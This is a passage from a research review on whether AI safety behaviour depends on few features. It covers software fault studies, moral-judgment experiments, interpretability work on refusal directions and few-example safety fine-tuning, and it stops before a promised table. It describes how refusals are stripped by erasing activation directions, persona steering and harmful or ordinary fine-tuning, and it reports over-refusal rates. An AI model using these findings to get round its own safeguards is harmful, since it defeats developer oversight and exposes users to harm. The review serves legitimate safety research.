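NIST (2016) reported in a bulletin that neither its researchers nor others had found a failure involving more than six conditions. Some famous failures were caused by a single condition. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its horizontal velocity was higher than the earlier Ariane 4's, and a zero in one database field disabled the warship USS Yorktown.

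The counts are less reliable than the percentages suggest. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to classify. Kuhn and Reilly point out that the reports cover only faults that somebody found, and that faults with few conditions may be easier to find. They also identify an error in the other direction, since people reporting server bugs often listed a whole configuration when only one or two settings mattered. The medical devices had been on sale, yet their failures mostly involved one or two conditions. One would expect released software to have more complicated failures than unfinished software, because testing should remove the simple faults.

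Kuhn and Reilly also found that the same condition often appeared in several server bugs, while nearly every condition in the browser reports was unique. Each browser failure needed only a few conditions, but the list of conditions that could matter kept growing with every bug, which counts against reading the table as evidence of few features. They note that a covering array requires testers to list the conditions from the specification in advance. Eighteen tests can cover every pair among 24,310 features, but they don't address features missing from that list.

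### From program faults to conduct

Applying these figures to an AI system's conduct requires care, because they are counts of the conditions that make a program go wrong, which can be far fewer than the conditions that determine the right output. When a program adds two 20-digit numbers, the first digit of the answer can depend on all 40 digits, because a carry can run the whole length of the sum. A bug in that program might still appear whenever two particular digits are both 9. The bug's condition can be this simple because the programmer has already supplied the complicated rule, and the bug is a small departure from it.

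Fewness is a claim about the right response, so the fault data don't directly support it. They are more relevant once a model already behaves well in most situations and its developer wants to find the remaining errors. If a few conditions are enough to trigger each of those errors, testing small combinations of conditions will find most of them. Whether that holds for language models has to be tested, and there is a reason to doubt that the software figures carry over. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that the numbers are low partly because programmers write simple conditions. Of 7,685 "if" and "while" expressions in the software of several aircraft systems, 74% contained one variable and 94% contained at most two, although one contained 19. A neural network has no short conditions written by a programmer, and each of its units combines many inputs.

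Conversations also differ from the inputs that covering arrays handle best. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. An agent's right action can depend on whether the user withdrew permission before or after asking for a file to be deleted, so tests have to vary the order of the messages as well as their content. The method also needs features with a few separate values, so a tester has to divide a continuous quantity, such as a dose or a degree of distress, into classes. Those classes may not be homogeneous in Hamlet and Taylor's sense.

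### Counting principles in moral choices

Human moral judgment gives a more direct test of whether only a few features matter, because researchers can vary the features of a case and see which ones change people's answers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) describes the largest such test, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each visitor saw 13 dilemmas and chose in each which of two groups should die. The groups had up to five members, drawn from 20 types of character, including a doctor, a pregnant woman, a criminal and a dog. The site collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

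The dilemmas varied nine factors: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, passengers or pedestrians, men or women, young or old, fit or less fit, higher or lower social status, crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car had to swerve. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three broad groups that differed in how strong some of these preferences were.

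These results do not show that nine features are enough for moral judgment. The researchers chose the nine, and visitors could not ask about others, such as whether the pedestrians had time to jump clear. The main analysis also averaged each factor's effect over all values of the others, which can hide interactions. If people spared women more often among the young, and men more often by the same margin among the old, the average effect of sex would be zero even though it mattered in both groups. The majority's choices are evidence of people's moral judgments, which may be mistaken.

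Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths looked for the missing interactions in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020). They began with a simple model that adds up the values of the characters on each side and shifts the balance using a few principles, such as one against killing people who are crossing legally. They compared it with a neural network trained on the same decisions, which could use any combination of the features. The usual way to improve a simple model is to look at where it disagrees with the data, but individual decisions are noisy. With enough data, the network's predictions follow the underlying pattern more closely than the raw decisions do, so the researchers looked at where the simple model disagreed most with the network, added a principle to account for the difference, and repeated the comparison.

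Several of the principles they added were interactions. People blamed adults for crossing illegally much more than they blamed children, so the effect of breaking the law depended on age. The preference for humans over animals was weaker when the human was a criminal. The researchers confirmed these effects in new experiments with other participants.

This is qualified support for the view that only a few features interact at a time. A model of additive principles accounted for much of people's judgment, and the exceptions the researchers could name involved small groups of features. But they were looking for exceptions that a person could understand, so a disagreement caused by seven features at once would have been harder for them to recognize and describe. The network had only the information in the dilemmas, so it cannot show whether features the designers left out matter. People may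 also use simpler rules for a forced choice about strangers than for deciding whether to report a friend.

### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that we need no set of principles, however long, to account for moral judgment, a view called moral particularism. His main argument, in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), is holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case can count for nothing, or count against it, in another. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I then find out that you stole it from a library, I may have no reason to return it to you. Dancy argues that reasons for belief work the same way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who knows they have taken a drug that makes blue things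 look red, it is a reason to believe it is blue.

In the terms used for software, holism is the claim that moral features interact. These interactions may involve only a few features at a time, as in the book example, which needs only two (who lent it and how they got it). The threat to the idea that a few features are enough comes from particularism's further claim that no finite list of exceptions is complete. Each exception might have its own exception, as when the police ask me to return the stolen book so that they can catch the thief. If that process has no end, there is no limit to the list of features or to how many can interact at once.

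Dancy also separates reasons from the conditions that allow them to be reasons. If I promised to do something, my promise is a reason to do it. The fact that nobody forced me to promise is not a further reason, but the promise would not count without it. Such conditions almost always hold, so a developer may collect thousands of examples of promises without including one made under threat. Those examples would give a model no evidence about whether duress matters, and a list of features based on them would probably leave it out.

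Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism is compatible with principles. For example, the principle "Pleasure counts in favor of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering" allows the effect of pleasure to vary. We can even remove the exception by redescribing the feature as "pleasure that isn't cruel", much as the paracetamol problem becomes simple for a model that tracks the total amount. Dancy can grant this for any one example and still ask why we should expect the list of qualifications to end.

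Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that right acts must share some pattern that different people can learn, even if nobody has managed to put it into words. People learn words such as "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and largely understand one another. If right acts had nothing in common apart from being right, those examples would give a learner no idea how to apply the word to new cases.

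Their argument is strong against the idea that morality has no pattern, but much weaker as support for the idea that only a few features matter. A pattern that a human brain can learn may still be far too long to write down as a list of principles, as Yudkowsky believes human values are. People also agree most about familiar cases, so much of their agreement doesn't show how well they would agree about strange ones. Children bring human emotions and years of living among other people to these examples, so their success doesn't show how many examples a language model would need to find the same pattern.

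## How language models represent harmfulness and refusal internally

If a language model has learned that many different requests are of the same kind, something inside it should be the same for all of them. Researchers can look for this by recording the numbers a model computes as it reads harmful and harmless requests, then comparing the two sets. Most of this work is about refusal, which is easy to recognize in a model's output. An influential 2024 result appeared to show that a single internal quantity determines whether a model refuses, but it doesn't support the conclusion that a model needs to tell apart only a few kinds of situation.

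### Activations, directions and steering

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Several of the studies below used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. The activations for one token at one layer are a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a way of moving from one point to another, such as raising the first number by 2 and lowering the ninth by 1. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, so that the activations for a request in French lie further along a "French" direction than those for a request in English.

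Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two directions picked at random in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero, so two directions with a similarity of 0.5 are clearly related, though far from identical.

The usual way to find a direction for harmful requests is the difference-in-means method. If H is a set of harmful prompts, S is a set of harmless ones, and x(t) is the list of activations for prompt t at a chosen layer and token, the direction is

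r = (1/|H|) Σ x(t) over H − (1/|S|) Σ x(t) over S,

where |H| and |S| are the numbers of prompts in each set. In words, it is the average harmful point minus the average harmless point.

This method returns one direction however many kinds of harmful request go into it. A toy example with two numbers instead of 4,096 shows the effect. Suppose that requests about weapons lie at (2, 0), requests about scams at (0, 2) and harmless requests at (0, 0). With equally many weapons and scam requests, the average harmful point is (1, 1), so r = (1, 1). That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each kind and matches neither exactly.

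The direction is also only correlated with harmfulness. If the harmful prompts in the sample happened to be shorter, the direction would partly reflect length. Researchers test whether it affects the model's behavior by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model reads a harmless request. If the model then refuses, the direction can cause refusal. The test is less reliable when the added push is large, because it can move the activations to a point that no real prompt would produce.

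### The single refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean activation on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at several token positions. They then kept the resulting direction that worked best on further examples.

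Adding this direction to the models' activations made them refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body. When the researchers erased the direction from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions stopped refusing most of them. The researchers concluded that a single direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

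This was strong evidence that refusal in these models has a simple control. But the test instructions were either plainly harmful or quite ordinary, so we can't infer much from the results about borderline requests. Finding one direction that controls refusal also doesn't rule out others.

### Families of directions

Researchers soon found other directions that control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions with the desired effects on refusal instead of averaging activations, and they found cones of them. A cone is the set of directions made by mixing some basic directions in non-negative amounts, and here every such mixture also controls refusal.

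They also found refusal directions that work independently of one another. Two directions at right angles can still interact, because a change along one in an early layer can cause a change along the other in a later layer. They therefore counted directions as independent only if intervening on one left the other unaffected throughout the model.

The search suggests the averaged direction contains more than refusal. Erasing it from the smallest Gemma 2 model lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. Erasing the direction the search found lowered the score only to 51.4.

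*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of request that a model might decline. Some were harmful, but others were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacks or treated the model as if it were human. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

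Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Stronger steering made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with about the same trade-off between the two in each case. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, which ranged from citing a policy to asking for missing context. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model refused nearly everything at the reported strengths, and any direction that has that effect will look like the others.

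Erasing the direction for safety refusals sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories. Those refusals must therefore rely partly on something other than that direction.

### Harmfulness apart from refusal

Much of the earlier work assumed that the refusal direction represents harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Chat software adds a few fixed markers after the user's text, and they compared the activations at the last token of that text with those at the last marker.

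At the end of the user's text, the model's internal representations were mostly grouped by whether the requests were harmful, even when the model had wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last marker after the text, they were instead grouped by whether the model had refused the requests. In Llama 2, the directions computed at the two positions had an average similarity of only about 0.1.

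Adding either direction can make a model refuse an ordinary request, so refusals alone don't distinguish their effects. To tell them apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changed how the model assessed the request, while the refusal direction mostly made it refuse. Further training the same models on examples of compliance made them accept harmful requests but hardly changed their internal harmfulness scores.

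This matters for uptake because sorting requests correctly and responding to them correctly correspond to different directions inside the models studied. Zhao and colleagues describe their study as an existence proof and did not test larger models.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm on one axis

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, appear to offer direct evidence that harms reduce to a few kinds. They trained a separate linear probe, a simple classifier that scores activations along one direction, for each of 55 subcategories of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They then asked how many axes were needed to account for the 55 directions.

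In all but one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a single axis accounted for at least 95% of the directions' energy, which is the sum of their squared lengths. If 55 directions have equal length and every pair has cosine similarity c, the main axis holds a share of (1 + 54c)/55, so a share of 95% requires c to be about 0.95. By this measure, the probes for hate and for employment scams point in almost the same direction.

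By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that in Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of only 0.6 with the directions for other categories. They used harmful questions from the same collection. If all 55 directions were only that similar, the main axis would hold about 61%. The refusal direction for the same category had an average similarity of 0.89 with the other refusal directions.

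Steering experiments supported the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues tried to make the model judge harmful requests from the hate category as harmless, using harmfulness directions from different categories. The direction for hate worked every time, as did the one for adult content. The direction for political campaigning worked 32% of the time, and the average across all categories was 52%.

The two studies used different methods and took activations from different places in the model, so neither refutes the other. But there are reasons to doubt that the single axis in Shah and colleagues' result captures harm in general:

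- They trained each probe on ten harmful questions and the same ten harmless instructions. All 55 probes could therefore succeed by detecting something peculiar to those ten instructions, such as their format.
- On new material, consisting of 100 harmful requests and 100 school mathematics problems, the combined probes were right only 65% of the time on average, where guessing would get 50%.
- When the researchers erased each probe's direction and trained new probes, the new ones were also accurate. The activations held further information about harm that the single axis had missed.
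- Erasing all 55 directions hardly changed how often the model answered harmful requests safely, which went from 89% to 91%.

The toy example shows how the third of these can happen. Subtracting the part of each point that lies along (1, 1) moves weapons requests to (1, −1) and scam requests to (−1, 1). Both are still separate from the harmless requests at (0, 0), and their directions are further apart than before.

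### Mistaken refusals depend on the task

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), Maskey, Dras and Naseem compared correct refusals with over-refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. Their over-refusals came from harmless tasks with alarming material, such as classifying the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" They collected 3,725 prompts covering 12 tasks and computed a separate direction for each task. They then measured how much of each set of directions a single direction could account for.

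| Model | Correct refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In all three models, correct refusals nearly share a single direction. Over-refusals share one less closely, but the gap is large only in Llama, and the researchers say their finding about over-refusals is weaker in the other two models. In Llama, activations grouped mainly by task, and wrongly refused requests lay among the requests the model answered for the same task. Erasing the shared refusal direction lowered correct refusals from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%, so it reduced the refusals developers want to keep more than the ones they want to remove.

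Over-refusal also varied by task. Llama wrongly refused 36.7% of translation requests and 24% of requests for keywords, but only 0.5% of requests to shuffle a sentence's words. The right response to alarming material depends on both the material and what the user wants done with it. A developer who corrects over-refusal on translation requests can't assume that the correction will carry over to requests for keywords.

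The labels are open to dispute. Maskey and colleagues count any refusal of a benign task as a mistake, however harmful the text it contains, but translating working instructions for a weapon could be harmful. People who sort requests into kinds by the right response might disagree about where that translation request belongs.

### Refusal and the model's persona

The persona a model adopts in a conversation also affects whether it refuses. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona from prompts that told the model to be compliant or the opposite. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along this direction reduced refusals on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. About 42% of the steered responses complied, and 56% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate. In Qwen 2.5 7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

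The persona direction's similarity to the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it was not simply the refusal direction reversed. Adding the refusal direction at late layers partly restored refusals, but adding it at an early layer did not. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computes the signal to refuse and that the persona prevents it from reaching the answer.

After adding a persona direction in Llama, the researchers restored refusals to 85.9% by erasing it two layers later. Erasing it at the same layer where they had added it restored refusals to 96.8%, while erasing a random direction did nothing. The 85.9% result is better evidence that the persona's influence on refusal passes through those late layers, because erasing the direction where it was added largely cancels the addition.

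If the finding holds for larger models and for personas that arise in ordinary conversation, then refusal depends on the assistant's persona, which should usually make no difference. For example, the assistant should respond to a request for a forged prescription in the same way whether it has been playing a strict librarian or an eager salesman. Training examples that vary only the request would not reveal that the model treats these two cases as different kinds.

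### Harmful requests in low-resource languages

The language of a request also shouldn't change the response. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights in 23 languages, sorted by how much of the web is written in each. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Khmer. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they still partly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

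To find out whether the models failed to detect the harm or detected it without refusing, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results were far above the 50% expected by chance. However, harmful prompts scored lower overall than in the high-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse.

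The models had therefore grouped harmful requests in Swahili with those in English well enough to rank them by harmfulness, but their threshold for refusing was calibrated to English. The researchers showed this by adjusting the threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language and steering each prompt accordingly. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from about 34 percentage points without intervention to 54.5.

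The paper's title slightly overstates this. Some prompts still got no refusal after the researchers added the harmfulness direction, and the researchers accept that weak separation may be part of the reason. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that harmfulness was close to undetectable in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Aziz and colleagues measured it in the middle layers, which may explain the difference.

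### From one direction to few kinds

A refusal can summarize a complicated judgment, just as a verdict of guilty or not guilty can summarize a trial with fifty witnesses. A model has to decide at some point whether to begin its answer with an apology or with help, so it is unsurprising that a single number can change that decision.

A single direction can control refusal even when the rule for refusing is complicated. Suppose that a request has twenty yes-or-no features, and the right response is to refuse whenever an odd number of them are "yes". Changing any one feature always changes the right response, so it depends on all twenty together. A network that computes this rule perfectly could still represent the result along one direction, and adding that direction would still cause refusals. Moral judgment is surely not like this, but the existence of a refusal direction doesn't rule it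 out.

If many kinds of harmful request produce the same internal signal, a model learning a new kind only has to connect it to a response it already has. That could make each kind easier to teach, but it doesn't reduce the number of kinds.

Evidence about fewness has to come from what feeds the direction. Zhong and Li describe earlier work by Lee and colleagues that divides refusal into three stages, in which the model detects harmful content, combines what it has detected along the refusal direction, and expresses the refusal in its late layers. The one-direction result is about the combining stage, and the number of kinds depends on the detecting stage. To show that the kinds are few, researchers would need to do several things there:

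- Identify the features that move a request along the direction, and show that a short list of them predicts the movement for requests from sources that played no part in finding the list.
- Vary those features in pairs and in larger groups, to find out whether each adds a fixed amount or depends on the others.
- Show that the list stops growing as they add new sorts of request.
- Compare the result with the right response, because a short list might describe a model that is simple and wrong.

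The evidence on the detection stage is mixed. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a core of features shared by many categories of refusal, and a long tail of features specific to particular refusal styles or subjects.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness scores of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It performed about as well as a specialized safety classifier on material similar to those examples. On OpenAI's content moderation test set, however, the version for Qwen2 caught only 20% to 51% of the unsafe messages, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the category being tested, such as 50 for sexual content, raised this to between 83% and 95%. The detector therefore usually needed examples from a new category to cover it, but a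 small number was enough.

The Llama 2 version seemed to be an exception, catching at least 80% in almost every category without the extra examples. But it also flagged about 65% of the safe messages in another set of conversations, so part of its success may have come from flagging too much.

### Training on internal states

If a kind of situation corresponds to a region of activations, a developer might train directly on that region instead of on inputs that lead to it. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and then trains the model to behave well on them. The search can only use inputs that a person or program can write, so a model that misbehaves only when given the factors of a number that nobody can yet factor would pass every such test.

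Paul Christiano suggested a way around this in 2019, and Evan Hubinger developed it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* the same year. In their proposal, the adversary can describe a situation, such as "the model sees the factors of this number", instead of producing an actual input. An overseer estimates how likely the model would be to behave unacceptably if the description were true, and training then lowers that probability. One description can cover a huge class of inputs, including ones that nobody can construct. But the overseer has to predict what the model would do without running it on the input, which requires a much better understanding of models' internal workings than anyone had at the time.

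Latent adversarial training is a simpler, practical relative of this idea. The adversary directly changes the model's activations by a limited amount to make the model misbehave, and training adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well anyway. Each altered set of activations represents all the inputs that would have produced similar activations.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper et al., 2024) tested training models against changes to their internal activations in image classification, text classification and text generation. Compared with adversarial training on inputs, this usually made models more robust to types of attack not included in training and usually did less harm to their ordinary performance. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) then aimed the changes at particular harmful behaviors in language models. This made the models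 more resistant to attempts to bypass refusal, and it removed planted misbehavior more effectively without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

The models improved on inputs that their developers had not supplied, but these gains fall short of covering a whole class of situations. The adversary can change activations only at certain layers and by a limited amount, and no one knows whether the activations it can reach include those that every harmful input would produce. Some altered activations may also match no possible input, so part of the training may go to situations that cannot occur.

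Zhao and colleagues found that some attempts to bypass refusal weakened the refusal signal while the model's harmfulness score stayed high, but that persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score itself. Training that only protects the refusal signal would address the first kind of attempt but could miss the second.

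## How few examples teach or undo a behavior

Uptake requires a model to learn each kind of situation from a manageable number of examples, and some reported numbers are very small. In 2023, one group turned a pretrained model into a useful assistant with a thousand examples. In January 2026, another used a single example to restore refusals that several models had lost. These results bear on uptake in different ways because they come from different tasks, which people often treat as one.

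Switching on a disposition means getting a model to respond in a way it already can. A pretrained model has read many polite refusals and can write one, but it doesn't reliably refuse when a user asks for something harmful. Restoring a disposition means bringing back one that later fine-tuning weakened. For example, a chatbot might start to answer harmful requests after a company trains it to write database queries. Teaching a distinction means getting a model to separate cases it doesn't yet tell apart. A hospital might want its chatbot to discuss a drug with some wards and not others, under a local rule that appears in no text the model has read.

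### Choosing among existing dispositions

Suppose a model already has N possible dispositions, all equally likely, and training only has to pick one. This takes log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If each example rules out half of the remaining dispositions, it gives one bit, so ten examples are enough to pick one of 1,024 dispositions, and twenty are enough for a million. A single example can also give about 10 bits, if only one disposition in 1,000 would produce the answer it contains.

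Restoring a disposition can take even less information. If fine-tuning has made the old disposition less likely without removing it, and its probability is now p, picking it out takes −log₂ p bits, or 3 bits if p is one in eight.

Teaching a new distinction can take far more examples. In the earlier case, where a coin toss decides whether to comply or refuse for each combination of 20 features, there are over a million separate facts to learn, and each label supplies at most one of them. Most real rules are much simpler. If the rule is to refuse any request that has a feature on a certain list, 20 well-chosen labels are enough to identify the right list among the 2²⁰ possible ones. But this works only if the learner already tracks those features and expects a rule of that form.

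This arithmetic shows only that a few examples could be enough, since fine-tuning adjusts weights rather than working through a list of candidates. It also doesn't show which disposition an example selects. A refusal to forge a prescription is consistent with refusing harmful requests, refusing requests about medicine, and refusing everything. If the model learns to refuse only harmful requests, something other than the example must have favored that disposition.

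### From a thousand examples to one

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of requests and answers. They concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning it into an assistant mainly selects how it uses that knowledge.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) rewrote harmful prompts as instructions, generated safe responses with a language model, and mixed some of the resulting 2,483 pairs into ordinary fine-tuning data. A small number of these pairs made the models noticeably safer, but too many made them refuse harmless requests.

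Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reported a much smaller number. They began with five chat models whose developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned each model on harmful answers until it complied with nearly every harmful test request. Then they trained it for ten passes on a single example in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. GPT-4.1 received ten examples instead of one because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that each model answered.

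| Model | Originally | After harmful fine-tuning | After the safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.0 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 |

The one-example repair worked equally well when the researchers used ten times as many harmful examples, and it hardly changed the models' scores on mathematics, summaries or database queries. But it returned each model only to roughly its original level of safety, or a little beyond. Mistral, which was less cautious than Llama from the start, had answered almost a quarter of the harmful requests before anyone tampered with it and still answered a sixth of them after the repair.

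The researchers explain the result through the gradient, the change in weights that would make the example's answer more likely. For each layer, the gradient is a large grid of numbers that can be split into simple components of decreasing size. The gradients were low-rank, meaning that a few components accounted for nearly everything. In the four open models, the 20 largest components out of thousands held between 86% and 95% of the gradient's energy. The gradients from single refusals also overlapped with the average gradient from all 256 candidate safety examples, at 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. Adding only the 20 largest components directly to the weights restored refusals.

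The low rank is weaker evidence than the overlap, because any short text produces a low-rank gradient. Each token contributes only one component to the gradient of a layer's weights. The overlap suggests that refusals of different requests push the weights in similar directions, which fits the earlier finding that many kinds of refusal share a direction in a model's activations.

The researchers chose their example from the 256 candidates with a search that compared the repaired model with both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The choice mattered somewhat. A single refusal from any of 11 specific categories of harm cut Llama 2's rate from 95.2% to between 0.6% and 16.4%, with malware the least effective. A single general refusal, such as the one about security checks, cut it to 0.3% or less.

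If a model refuses to help with scams after seeing one refusal about malware, it may already have grouped the two together as harmful, or it may have become quicker to refuse anything that sounds alarming. The researchers ran no benchmark for over-refusal, and their tests on ordinary tasks don't separate these explanations, because tasks such as mathematics problems rarely sound alarming. When they added the 20 components to the weights at more than about 1.2 times the normal strength, the model began to refuse harmless requests.

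### Starting without the disposition

Models with less earlier safety training need more examples. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instruction examples mixed with safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' set. They chose the safety examples either at random or by taking only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over categories of harm. The table shows the percentage of harmful test prompts, reworded to get past refusals, that the model answered unsafely. Without any safety examples, it answered about 58% of them unsafely.

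| Safety examples | Chosen at random | Refusals spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the one-example result, because the test prompts were harder and the safety examples were a small part of a much larger training run. A fairer comparison is between two versions of Llama 3 that Pham and colleagues trained in the same way, one only pretrained and the other already trained as a chat assistant. With 50 random safety examples, the pretrained version scored 2.09 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, and the chat version scored 1.28. Increasing the number of examples to 100 lowered the pretrained version's score by 0.29 and the chat version's by 0.45.

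Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, found a similar pattern. They fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, adding one randomly chosen safety example for every 100 task examples. With safety examples from the Aegis dataset, the average share of harmful requests that Llama 3 answered fell from 20.2% to 7.5%. Mistral's share fell from 78.8% to 37.8%. It had been by far the least safe of the three models before fine-tuning.

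### Which examples do the most

Pham and colleagues sorted safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it, then trained a separate model on 50 examples of each type. Training on refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. Spreading the examples evenly over categories of harm also helped when there were few examples. With 150 examples, the even spread gave a harmfulness score of 1.32, compared with 1.48 for random selection, but with 500 both gave 0.64, probably because a random sample of that size included enough of each category.

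*DataRx* argues that the best examples are those the model currently gets wrong. In the terms used above, an example the model would already answer correctly rules out very little. The method has the model answer each harmful request in a safety dataset, then uses the model's activations to measure how much more strongly the dataset's answer expresses refusal than the model's own answer does. It chooses the examples with the largest gaps. With Aegis, Llama 3's average was 4.3% with examples chosen this way, compared with 7.5% with random examples.

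Choosing examples by the gap beat choosing them at random by much more with another dataset, BeaverTails, but mainly because random examples from it did harm. Llama 3's average was 20.2% without any safety examples, 59.2% with random ones, and 13.7% with those chosen by the gap. The abstract compares 13.7% with 59.2%, although the improvement over adding no safety data was only about 6.5 percentage points. The researchers blame noisy examples in BeaverTails, so a developer can't assume that examples labeled as safety data will make a model safer.

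### Too many refusals

Pham and colleagues confirmed Bianchi and colleagues' finding that models refuse more harmless requests as the number of safety examples grows. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found the same trade-off in models fine-tuned on mathematics problems. In some of their runs, adding more safety examples even made the model answer a larger share of harmful requests. They suggest that the examples covered too few situations, so the model learned particular patterns of risk but not the broader boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

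This trade-off is to be expected if most of the safety examples come from one side of the boundary. Suppose the right answer to a question about a drug depends only on the dose, on a scale of 1,000 steps, and the assistant should warn against any dose above some step. Ten well-chosen labels can locate that step, since each one halves the range where it might be. Ten thousand examples that warn against obviously fatal doses would locate it no better than one such example would. The learner would still have to guess where the step is, and it could reduce its errors on those examples simply by giving more warnings.

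In some safety examples, the answer wrongly refuses a harmless request, which teaches a model to do the same. In Bianchi and colleagues' set, a request to research the laws on store robberies in Kentucky gets the answer "No", followed by a warning that robbery is a serious crime.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) worked with VibeThinker-3B, a small model that further training had made better at reasoning but less safe. They trained it on both harmful and harmless prompts, 15 of each, rewarding it for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the harmless ones. Its share of unsafe responses to 200 harmful test prompts fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of the model it was built from, and its accuracy on mathematics barely changed.

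The method generated 90,000 responses to the 30 prompts, and another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the responses. Most of what VibeThinker learned about good and bad answers came from these grades, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of how much information the training supplied. Latif and colleagues also caution that they trained only one model with one random seed, that the same grader judged the final test, and that they still need to test for over-refusal.

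### Refusals lost through ordinary fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a few examples can also remove a model's safety behavior. The fine-tuning data need not contain anything harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. They tested both the released models and versions they had first given extra training in refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models answered before and after fine-tuning on the 100 examples.

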